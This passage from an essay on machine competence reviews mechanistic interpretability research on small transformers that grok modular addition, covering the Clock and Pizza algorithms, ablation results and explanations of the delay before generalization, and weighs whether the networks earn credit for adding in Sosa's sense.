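The test compares the neurons' inputs with their outputs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test does not explain how the neurons turn one into the other.

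### Individual neurons and attention heads

The ten quantities are totals over hundreds of neurons, and a total can look tidy even if the individual neurons do not. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried to describe each neuron's output with a formula that uses only sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, and products of two of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, such a formula accounted for over 85% of the variation in output.

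The 433 neurons form five groups, one for each key frequency, and each group affects the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine at its own frequency. The 44 neurons at frequency 14, for instance, contribute almost nothing to the logits at the other four frequencies. The network thus runs five separate calculations and combines them only at the end, as the algorithm requires. Adding up unrelated neurons seems unlikely to produce this division.

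The share of attention that each head gives to the first number also follows a wave at one frequency as the two inputs vary, and a simple formula accounts for 97.9% to 99.1% of the variation. In two of the heads, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52, the information carried over consists mainly of waves at the same frequency as the attention. Multiplying this information by the share of attention gives the kind of products used in the identities.

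The remaining two heads seem to work as amplifiers. Their shares of attention vary in opposite directions, so the variations cancel out, and both heads pass on waves at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these heads to compensate. If so, the neurons must supply most of the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

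### Removing parts of the network

These findings show that the network's internal numbers fit the algorithm. To test whether the network's answers depend on the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues ran ablation experiments. In some they removed the parts the algorithm needs, and in others they removed everything else.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
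| Keep only the neurons' cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms | 0.000000055 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten quantities | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten quantities | 5.27 |

Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, so what the formulas miss hardly matters. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%. This removal should have raised the loss if the algorithm left out an important part of how the network adds, so the rest of the network's activity seems to interfere slightly with the addition.

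These improvements matter less than the fact that removing so much did no harm. They are too small to affect the answers, which were already right. The loss on a wrongly answered pair is at least 0.69, so even one wrong answer among thousands of pairs would raise the average far above the small values in the table.

When the researchers removed the ten quantities and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing. The network is therefore very unlikely to solve new sums by a second method that the researchers overlooked.

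Millière and Buckner note that ablation can mislead because one neuron often contributes to several functions, so removing it can disrupt much more than the function under study. A drop in performance may then show only that the network is damaged. Nanda and colleagues reduced this problem by removing frequencies as well as neurons and comparing the effects. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss, while removing any of the other 51 did not. They also tracked two of these ablations during training, as restricted loss and excluded loss.

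If the network has a competence to add, these results narrow its seat, in Sosa's sense, from all the weights to those that produce and use the ten quantities, because the network needs these quantities to add but can do without most of its other activity.

### How general the finding is

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on the four other networks they had trained with different random seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and mostly different ones. One network, for instance, used 40, 44 and 53. Chance in training therefore affects which frequencies a network uses, but not its algorithm. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

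They found variants of the algorithm in networks with two layers, with moduli of 53 and 109, and with larger shares of training data. All of their networks that were trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of it. The cosine formula did not always fit as closely. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, which used only two frequencies, it accounted for 63.9% of the variation in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random neurons during training, used up to nine frequencies, and some of them fit the formula less well too.

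In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) re-examined the original network, whose weights are public. They confirmed that it gets all 12,769 pairs right and has the same five key frequencies. They then gave it inputs that do not correspond to any number, such as points between two numbers on a circle or slightly off the circle.

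If the network followed the identities exactly when multiplying coordinates, moving one input around a tiny circle would move the result around a tiny circle too. In the real network, the result typically traced an ellipse about twice as long as it was wide. It went around in the opposite direction at 1% of the points that Fuentes and colleagues tested for frequency 14 and at 21% for frequency 42.

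The network therefore only approximates the composition of rotations. This does not seem to affect its answers, since the distortion for a given pair of inputs was almost unrelated to how far the right answer scored above the others. It also doesn't count against the network's competence to add modulo 113, because the inputs for that task are whole numbers and the network never has to add the points in between.

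## How complete the reverse engineering is

In their abstract, Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm their networks learned. They had strong evidence for the rotations, but "fully" was premature because their cosine formula left 5% of the variation in the logits unexplained and they did not explain how the neurons turn their inputs into their outputs. Other researchers have since worked out much of what the neurons do. They have also found networks that seem to add by a different procedure, and questioned whether any trained network uses the pure Clock algorithm.

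The argument's third premise is that the network's right answers manifest a competence to add. If researchers keep revising their account of how a network gets from 55 and 71 to 13, they may not know enough to say that the 13 comes from that competence.

### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers that add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. Model A has constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. Constant attention can add the coordinates of two numbers but cannot multiply them. Both models reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

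Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A uses a procedure they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between two points on a circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. So do 10 and 6, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza, so a network can find the sum by determining which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

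To score a candidate c, the network in effect doubles the angle of the midpoint, which makes the two ends of each line coincide, and compares the result with the angle of c. For a circle with frequency k, where w is again 2πk/P, the score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock algorithm's score. The other is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 1 when a and b are the same number and shrinks to 0 as they move to opposite sides of the circle.

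The Pizza algorithm is weak when the two inputs are at opposite points on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite when P is odd, but with P = 59 the extra factor still falls below 0.03 for the worst pairs. The right answer's lead shrinks by the same factor, so a little noise can produce a wrong answer.

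In return, the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which neurons produce easily, instead of the product of the two inputs. Each neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so if one receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, a few absolute values can approximately double an angle.

### Two networks compared

Zhong and colleagues first tested how the logits respond to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. In the Pizza algorithm only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the same change to either embedding has the same effect, while in the Clock algorithm the effects generally differ. The average similarity between the two effects was 99.4% in Model A and 33.4% in Model B. The logit of the right answer also depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in Model A, but not in Model B.

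They then reduced the embedding to a single circle and left the rest of the network as it was. For each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names of the two models.)

With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% for these three circles, possibly because that test left more of the embedding in place. Model B reached 100% with three circles.

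Model A also had three fainter circles, each paired with a main one. Numbers opposite each other on a main circle are side by side on the paired fainter circle, so the fainter circle works best where the main one fails. With all six circles, Model A was right on every pair. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fainter circles matter more early in training, before weight decay shrinks them.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports on many networks trained with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention to see what determines the algorithm. By the paper's measures, networks with strong attention used the Clock algorithm and networks with weak attention used the Pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to use the Clock. Some networks in between may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

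Many accurate networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their threshold was strict, so some of the networks that failed may still use less tidy circles. But evidence that one network adds by rotation doesn't show that every accurate network does.

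### How the neurons double an angle

Yip and colleagues examined 151 networks with constant attention to find out how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one particular direction, and its output weights favour the candidates at about twice that angle. Adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, where each neuron supplies one rectangle. The area in question is

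∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ is the neuron's phase, which ranges over a full turn, and ReLU replaces a neuron's negative total with zero. With infinitely many neurons at evenly spread phases, the sum would equal the Clock score exactly, apart from the factor for the distance between the inputs. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely has 512 neurons, and its error was 3% to 5% at each of its four key frequencies.

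Yip and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of understanding, which is to calculate from the weights alone how large the neurons' error can get. Running the network on every pair confirms what the neurons compute but requires no insight into how they do it. Using the idea of rectangles, Yip and colleagues proved that the error in their main network is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They would have had no such limit without the idea, so the idea captures something real about the network. But the limit is more than ten times the actual error, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand why the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel so well.

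In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten of the 512 neurons.

Their main network has constant attention, so it should follow the Pizza formula, but that formula accounted for only 86% of the variation in its logits, while the Clock formula accounted for 98%. This is because most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. The second wave raises the score of the right answer when the inputs are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza score is weak. The combined score depends much less on the distance between the inputs than the Pizza score alone, so it resembles a Clock's.

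This is consistent with the 99% and 75% figures that Zhong and colleagues reported, because they had reduced the embedding to one circle, which removes the second wave. A network can therefore work like a Pizza on each circle and still produce the logits of a Clock.

### Noisy neurons and false peaks

A single neuron is a poor guide to the sum. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives a formula for how much one neuron contributes to the score of a candidate c. Apart from a factor for the distance between the inputs, the contribution is a sum of three waves:

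cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)

Only the first wave reliably peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise whose peaks depend on the neuron's phase φ. The majority vote cancels this noise if the neurons at one frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle.

The formula comes from an idealized network whose neurons square their totals instead of replacing negative ones with zero. To justify the substitution, the researchers changed the rule in a trained network of 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. When the neurons squared their totals or took absolute values, the network still got every pair right. When they cubed their totals or passed them on unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. The network therefore depends on its neurons' responses to large negative and large positive totals not fully canceling, which is true of both the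 original rule and squaring.

Even a perfect vote leaves some error. The factor for the distance between the inputs creates false peaks at a + a and b + b, half as high as the true one. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the true peak is at 13 and the false ones are at 6 and 20. The right answer still has the highest peak, by a fixed margin for any two different inputs.

The abstract describes this work as a "full mechanistic interpretation", three years after Nanda and colleagues said they had "fully" reverse engineered their network. It explains a step that they left open, but for a simpler network without attention. In most experiments, the researchers trained this network on the complete addition table, leaving no pairs for testing.

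### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms in practice. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the neurons at a given frequency. In both networks these inputs formed a filled disc, the pattern that midpoints make, rather than the circle they would form if attention had already added the angles. Two dimensions captured over 99% of their variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with constant and with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

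Their own data support a weaker conclusion. The two designs were very similar, but the remaining differences were statistically significant. On the test with small changes to the embeddings, the designs still differed strongly on average, though not in every case. With ordinary attention, a few neurons also received a wave that depends on the sum a + b, which constant attention cannot produce. The networks were also trained on 90% of the pairs modulo 59 with very weak weight decay, conditions very different from those Nanda and colleagues used.

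The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a Clock. If a Clock requires the attention heads to add the angles before the neurons do anything, the disc is good evidence against a Clock. But Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention heads and the neurons together. The disc does not contradict this, because neurons that start from midpoints can still produce the cosine and sine of w(a + b).

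McCracken and colleagues look for a more abstract description that covers both algorithms. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. Since 91 is 7 × 13, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a set called a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

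A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use this way, but circles can serve a similar purpose. In the earlier example with P = 113, 5, 21, 29 and 110 lie close to the right answer, 13, on the circle with frequency 14. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbours an approximate coset. Each frequency has a different set around 13, much as each factor of 91 has a different set around 10, so they call the procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem into at most about log P parts, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grows at the same rate.

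In a test of the account, replacing neurons with idealized waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of designs and training settings. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which is not prime, favoured frequencies that divide 66, for which the sets are exact cosets. This preference is good evidence for the account, because rotations alone give no reason to expect it.

The unified account from McCracken and colleagues applies to both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves open how the neurons find the sets. They compare it to the description of a standard search procedure that programmers can implement in several ways. They also do not know how many neurons a frequency needs, or why networks with trainable embeddings use only a few frequencies while some simpler networks use all of them. They suggest that the networks may learn something that everyone has so far missed.

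### The dispute over permutations

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about a related task, combining permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and doing two in a row gives another permutation. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and unlike in addition, the order in which two are combined can change the result.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extended the idea of rotation to combining permutations. A matrix, which is a square table of numbers, can represent each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices combines their permutations. The paper concluded that the network multiplies these matrices and compares the product with each candidate answer. Its evidence was mostly of the same kind as the evidence for modular addition.

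In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the same set-up and concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into cosets. In their account, a neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a particular object in a particular position. With five objects and five positions there are 25 such checks, and together they identify any of the 120 permutations. Stander and colleagues write that they "completely reverse engineer" the network, but they warn that it is hard to be confident about such conclusions, even for a task this simple.

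Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had overlooked part of the structure. The network's weights contain small sets of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The matrices that Chughtai and his co-authors described shuffle these points among themselves. Descriptions in terms of matrices and of sorting can therefore both be partly right about the same weights.

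Wu and colleagues then used their combined explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, three times faster than by testing every pair of inputs. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and less for the other 55%. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

This dispute is the best reason for caution about modular addition. A careful team used similar methods on small, accurate networks, and other careful researchers still found its published account incomplete or wrong. The account of modular addition is better supported mainly because more groups have examined it and most of them have found the same waves.

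### Whether explanations are unique

Further research may not settle such disputes, because a network's behaviour can have more than one acceptable explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that the usual standards for explaining a network do not single out one explanation. Researchers can start by looking for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. In the experiments, several parts reproduced the behaviour, and a single part allowed several interpretations. Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched it in several places.

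These results make any single kind of evidence less convincing. For example, even if a formula fits a network's internal numbers well, a different formula might fit them equally well. The paper points to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. Nanda and colleagues partly met this requirement by both analyzing the weights and running ablations.

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on how the competing explanations differ. The Pizza algorithm and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem can both be true of one network, just as a recipe and a chemical analysis can both be true of one cake. Conflicting accounts of which neurons perform the addition would be more serious, but they would not cast doubt on the network's ability to add. An explanation in which the network looks up stored answers would, but none of the competing explanations is of that kind.

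### Whether credit requires one correct description

There is some reason to withhold credit for a network's success until researchers have the one correct description of how it succeeded. Credit applies to individual answers, and whether an answer was lucky can depend on fine detail. Suppose a Pizza network correctly adds two numbers that are nearly opposite on one of its circles. The network was lucky if that circle alone determined the answer, because noise would then have decided the outcome, but the answer was secure if the other circles determined it. Someone who knows only that the network contains some stable mechanism cannot tell which happened.

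The neurons' errors cancel out in the majority vote, as do the two errors in the proof by Lackey's student Isabella. But the network's errors, unlike Isabella's, cancel systematically for every pair of inputs, because the phases are evenly spread. Nobody could have known this without a detailed description of the network.

The opposing view is that credit requires only a stable mechanism of the right kind that produces the answer. People credited archers and mental calculators with skill long before anyone studied the brain, and nobody has a complete description of how a brain adds. Sosa's definition requires a competence to have a basis in the one who has it, but nobody has to be able to describe that basis. People can also use different methods and deserve the same credit. One pupil might add 38 and 45 by carrying digits, and another by adding 40 and 45 and subtracting 2. Both are right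 through a competence to add, and their teacher can credit them without knowing which method each used. The Clock and the Pizza could likewise be two ways of having the same competence.

Defenders of this view can also define the right kind of mechanism without settling the disputes. It has to compute the answer from both numbers by steps that apply to every pair, and the answer has to depend on those steps. The network meets the first condition under each of the Clock, Pizza and Chinese Remainder accounts. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues are evidence that their main network also meets the second.

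The second view gives the better account of what credit is, because whether an answer came from a competence is a fact about the network, and revising a paper cannot change it. The first view is right about evidence. To justify giving credit, researchers need a description detailed enough to rule out stored answers and lucky cancellation, but they don't need to settle every other question about the mechanism.

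The third premise can therefore survive the revisions, at least for networks that researchers have reverse engineered. It may not hold for the many accurate networks without clearly circular embeddings, whose procedures Zhong and colleagues did not identify. The revisions do more damage to the fifth premise, that no other case is as well evidenced, because engineers' description of a pocket calculator is more complete and less disputed than any description researchers have of these networks.

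## What the delay before generalization shows

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained spent thousands of epochs answering its training pairs perfectly and most other pairs wrongly, whereas a pocket calculator can add from the first time someone switches it on. This history could strengthen the case for crediting the network, because researchers can compare it before and after it learned to add. But the delay could also be a side effect of the training settings that is irrelevant to credit. Deciding between these views requires knowing what happened inside the network during the delay.

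### Restricted and excluded loss

Accuracy on the test pairs stays low for most of the delay, so it doesn't show whether the network is making progress. Nanda and colleagues therefore turned two of their ablations into measures they could apply throughout training. Both measures treat the logits as a sum of waves in the two inputs.

Restricted loss is the loss calculated from only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. A low restricted loss means that the rotations alone are enough to add. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A network that relies on stored answers, which are probably spread over all 56 frequencies, should do almost as well without these five, while one that adds by rotation should do badly.

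Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep or remove only because they had already analyzed the finished network. They also tried a version of excluded loss that doesn't depend on that analysis. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest loss, and it gave broadly similar curves. But they had no way to predict when accuracy on the test pairs would jump.

### Three phases of training

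The measures divide the main training run into three phases:

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

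During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is learning to answer the training pairs without the frequencies it will later depend on.

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation ("circuit" is the researchers' word for a mechanism inside a network), the usual curves stay almost flat. But excluded loss rises, which means that the network's answers to the training pairs depend more and more on the key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change. In cleanup, the sum falls faster as the memorizing mechanism shrinks, and the network starts to answer the test pairs correctly.

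The jump in accuracy therefore comes after most of the generalizing mechanism has formed. Until the jump, the memorizing mechanism interferes by adding noise to the logits for pairs whose answers it has not stored. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the half-trained network's logits, its performance improved. However, restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the generalizing mechanism was still developing then.

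Late in circuit formation, the network resembles Sosa's skilled driver who is drunk. The seat of the competence is largely in place, but the network is in no shape to use it. The network also doesn't become competent at any single epoch, because the mechanism grows gradually. This counts against the idea that training wandered at random until it found a solution.

### Why training replaces stored answers

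At epoch 1,400 the network already gets every training pair right, but training continues to change it. The loss can still fall if the right answer's logit rises further above the others, which requires larger weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking them.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their account on this conflict. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two mechanisms both answer the training pairs correctly, training strengthens the more efficient one and weight decay shrinks the other. Grokking occurs if the generalizing mechanism is more efficient but slower to learn. The network then memorizes first and generalizes later, though the best balance may keep a weak memorizing mechanism alongside the strong generalizing one.

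The amount of training data determines which mechanism is more efficient. A procedure for adding works for any number of pairs, so it doesn't need larger weights when the training data grows, whereas a memorizing mechanism has to store every additional pair. Varma and colleagues confirmed this difference on addition modulo 113. They produced networks that only memorized by training on random answers, which follow no rule. They produced networks that only generalized by using large training sets, and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the expected waves. With more data, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalizing networks did not.

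It is less clear why the generalizing mechanism takes longer to learn. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Varma suggested that the mechanism has several parts that are useful only together. A network can memorize one pair without memorizing any other, so each small step toward memorization lowers the loss. But if an output depends on the product of two weights and both are tiny, increasing either one has almost no effect. The weights grow slowly at first, then faster once both are larger.

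This account doesn't explain some cases of grokking. Power and colleagues' longest run generalized without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete for that reason. They suspect that ordinary training also somewhat favours efficient mechanisms, and that weight decay strengthens this effect.

### Reversion to memorizing

If memorizing becomes less efficient with every extra training pair and adding does not, the two should be equally efficient at some critical amount of data. Below that amount, training should favour memorizing, even in a network that can already add. Varma and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks on the complete table until they added perfectly, then continuing with only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the pairs left out fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. The change from high to low accuracy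 was sharp and came at the same amount of data whatever the strength of the weight decay, as predicted.

The networks lost the ability after further training on a smaller set of pairs, which contained no wrong answers or new examples and which they already got right. Their competence could still have been a stable disposition, because a network cannot revert while its weights stay fixed, and further training changes the network rather than exercising its competence. People also lose skills, and this does not make their earlier successes any less creditable.

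Near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of memorization and generalization. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six improved late and only partly, one of them to 83% accuracy on the test pairs. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

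Given these results, some of Nanda and colleagues' networks that failed to generalize may have been stopped too early. Their networks trained on 20% of the table had about 2,550 pairs, which is above this range, so they might well have generalized if training had continued past 40,000 epochs. With a modulus of 53, networks generalized only when the researchers raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. If Varma and colleagues are right, stronger weight decay does not change which mechanism is more efficient, so it presumably just shortened a delay that would otherwise have lasted longer than the training run.

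### How long the delay lasts

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the length of the delay. They treat it as the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights of the memorizing solution to the size of those of the generalizing solution:

delay ∝ (1/γ) × log(S₁/S₂)

S₁ is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorized its training pairs, and S₂ is the same sum after it has generalized. The shrinkage rate γ depends mainly on the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) multiplied by the weight decay. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment this product is 0.001, so a weight that no longer helps lower the loss would halve in about 700 steps.

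In 293 training runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate. The ratio S₁/S₂ ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, but the delay depends on its logarithm, so the highest ratio should make the delay only about two-thirds longer than the lowest. When a network memorized its training data, Truong and colleagues could also estimate how long the delay would be, with an average error of about 35%. On a different task, determining whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of ones, the weights grew instead of shrinking, and none of the 15 runs had a delay. The theory assumes weight decay or something like it, so it doesn't cover Power and colleagues' longest run either.

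The delay also depends on the size of the network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of the table for modular division. They measured how long networks of each size took to generalize and to memorize the same amount of random data. Small networks generalized faster than they could memorize, so they had no delay. Larger networks were faster at both, but their memorization sped up more, and above a certain size they memorized first.

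Across ten moduli between 97 and 139, the network size at which the two times were equal was a good predictor of the size at which every run had a delay, although the delay set in at networks about 32% smaller. Song and Ye extrapolated their curves and predicted that no network size would consistently produce a delay for moduli above about 168. The prediction held for 193, 197 and 199, but they found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. Nanda and colleagues had similarly found earlier that networks trained on addition with a modulus of 401 and the usual 30% of the table generalized immediately at every strength of weight decay they tried.

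### What changes inside the network

Varma told Filan that the memorizing and generalizing mechanisms definitely share weights rather than occupying separate parts of the network. Many of the weights that are large while a network memorizes are still large after it has generalized, far more than chance would explain.

Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, tested the proposal that the neurons first memorize the answers and attention later takes over by working them out. Yang trained 12 two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47 and compared each one shortly before and just after it generalized. To measure what the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons contributed, Yang replaced their outputs with averages in every combination and recorded how much the predictions worsened.

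All three contributed more to the test answers after generalization in all 12 networks. Contrary to the proposal, attention contributed more than the neurons to the training answers while the networks were still memorizing. The main change was in the form of the information. Products of waves at five frequencies accounted for 67% to 92% of the gain that Yang traced to first-layer attention, depending on how Yang replaced the missing outputs. Yang concludes that grokking recodes a mechanism that already runs through the whole network.

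The change was easier to locate in a much larger network, with 48 layers, that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained on arithmetic modulo 97 in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. After 1,000 steps, attention heads throughout the network influenced the answers. After 100,000 steps, only those in the first 16 and last 16 layers did, and skipping the middle layers made almost no difference.

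Largely the same weights supported recall at first and addition later, so the network's ability to add does not reside in a module that was idle during memorization and then switched on. A researcher therefore cannot tell which competence the network has by looking at which parts are active.

### Why the new mechanism uses waves

A preference for small weights does not by itself explain why training finds rotations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the addition table. Adding *k* to the first number shifts the row of answers by *k* places. Shifting a wave changes only its starting point, so early in training, when the weights are small, waves of different frequencies grow or shrink almost independently.

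In the network studied there, each neuron has a list of weights for the first number, one for the second, and one for the possible answers. How fast a wave grows in one list depends on the product of its strengths in the other two. If its strength u is the same in all three, and the starting points of the waves fit together, the growth equation simplifies to

du/dt = Cu² − λu

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the training set-up. The wave grows only if u starts above λ/C. Otherwise weight decay removes it. When u is only slightly above this threshold, growth is very slow at first and then accelerates, which fits Varma's suggestion that parts useful only in combination take longer to learn.

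*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reaches a similar result in a different way. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest with its waves best aligned wins. This helps to explain why networks with different random seeds use different frequencies. But they all use waves because of the structure of addition, so it is no coincidence that the mechanism suits the task.

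### The delay as a controlled comparison

The delay supports the case for credit because it allows a comparison of the same network before and after it generalizes. At epochs 1,400 and 14,000, the network has the same design, the same training pairs and the same perfect accuracy on them, and only the weights differ. The earlier network fails on most other pairs and does not need the key frequencies, while the later one succeeds and depends on them. Comparing a pupil who has memorized sums with one who can carry digits is less controlled, because the two children may also differ in other ways.

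At epoch 1,400, the network answers the training pairs accurately without depending on the few frequencies that the finished network uses. The comparison therefore also answers a possible objection to the ablation experiments, that any accurate network of this design would depend on a few frequencies, however it got its answers. The finished network alone could not rule this out. This strengthens the second premise of the argument for credit, that the grokked network has a competence to add. It also gives some support to the fifth premise, about the quality of the evidence, because nobody can observe a pocket calculator at a stage when it has only memorized.

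But researchers can make much the same comparison without a delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, so that it only memorized, its excluded loss did not rise. This suggests that the generalizing mechanism never formed. Varma and colleagues produced memorizing networks by training them on random answers. Networks like these can serve as a baseline for a network that generalized straight away. The delay is convenient because memorization and generalization can then be compared within a single training run.

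### Competence without a delay

A network can become competent without a delay before generalization. Nanda and colleagues' four networks trained on 60% or more of the table had no delay, but they use the same algorithm as the main network. In three of them, the cosine formula fits the logits even better than it does in the main network.

Another experiment used a transformer trained to add five-digit numbers. When it was trained on new random sums at every step, it did equally well on training and test data throughout, although it learned individual digits of the answer in sudden steps. When it was trained on only 700 examples, a gap opened between training and test performance. The delay therefore comes from repeating a limited set of examples, and sudden learning can happen without the delay.

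Song and Ye's smallest successful networks provide even better evidence of competence without a delay. Song and Ye estimate that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For a modulus of 113, the answers to half of the division table come to about 43,300 bits, so storing them should take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that answered nearly all training and test pairs correctly had slightly fewer. If the estimate is right, these networks were too small to store all the answers in their training data, whereas a large network that groks could have relied on storage at first.

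*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* removes the delay in another way, by training on the complete table, which makes training more stable and the results easier to interpret. With no unseen pairs, there can be no late rise in test accuracy, and a lookup table would also get a perfect score. All the evidence that the network performs addition therefore comes from its mechanism. Each neuron's weights closely follow a wave of a single frequency, and together the neurons use all 11 frequencies available modulo 23.

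In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the test score first showed that the network could add pairs it hadn't been trained on, and the analysis then explained how. A network trained on the whole table can't be tested this way, because no pairs are left over. We can only ask whether it could have added a pair if that pair had been left out of its training. It may still have a competence to add, because Sosa's definition doesn't depend on whether the examples used in learning covered every case.

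### Late success without competence

A late rise in accuracy also does not guarantee competence. Varma and colleagues showed this, without intending to, in a simulation they built to check their theory. Its two mechanisms were both lookup tables. One held right answers for the training pairs and wrong answers for the test pairs, while the other held right answers for both. Training could only adjust how strongly each table affected the output. When the second table was more efficient but slower to gain strength, the simulation produced the familiar curves, with perfect training performance first and good test performance much later.

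The researchers put the test answers into this simulation, so no part of it learns to add. Its curve still has the same shape as that of a trained network, which is never given those answers. The curve alone therefore cannot show that a system has moved from recalling answers to computing them.

Late generalization also occurs in models much simpler than a transformer. The bibliography *'grokking (NN)' directory* lists a 2023 paper by Levi and colleagues on linear estimators, subtitled "A Solvable Model That Groks without Understanding". A linear estimator multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results throughout training, so it cannot switch to a different kind of procedure.

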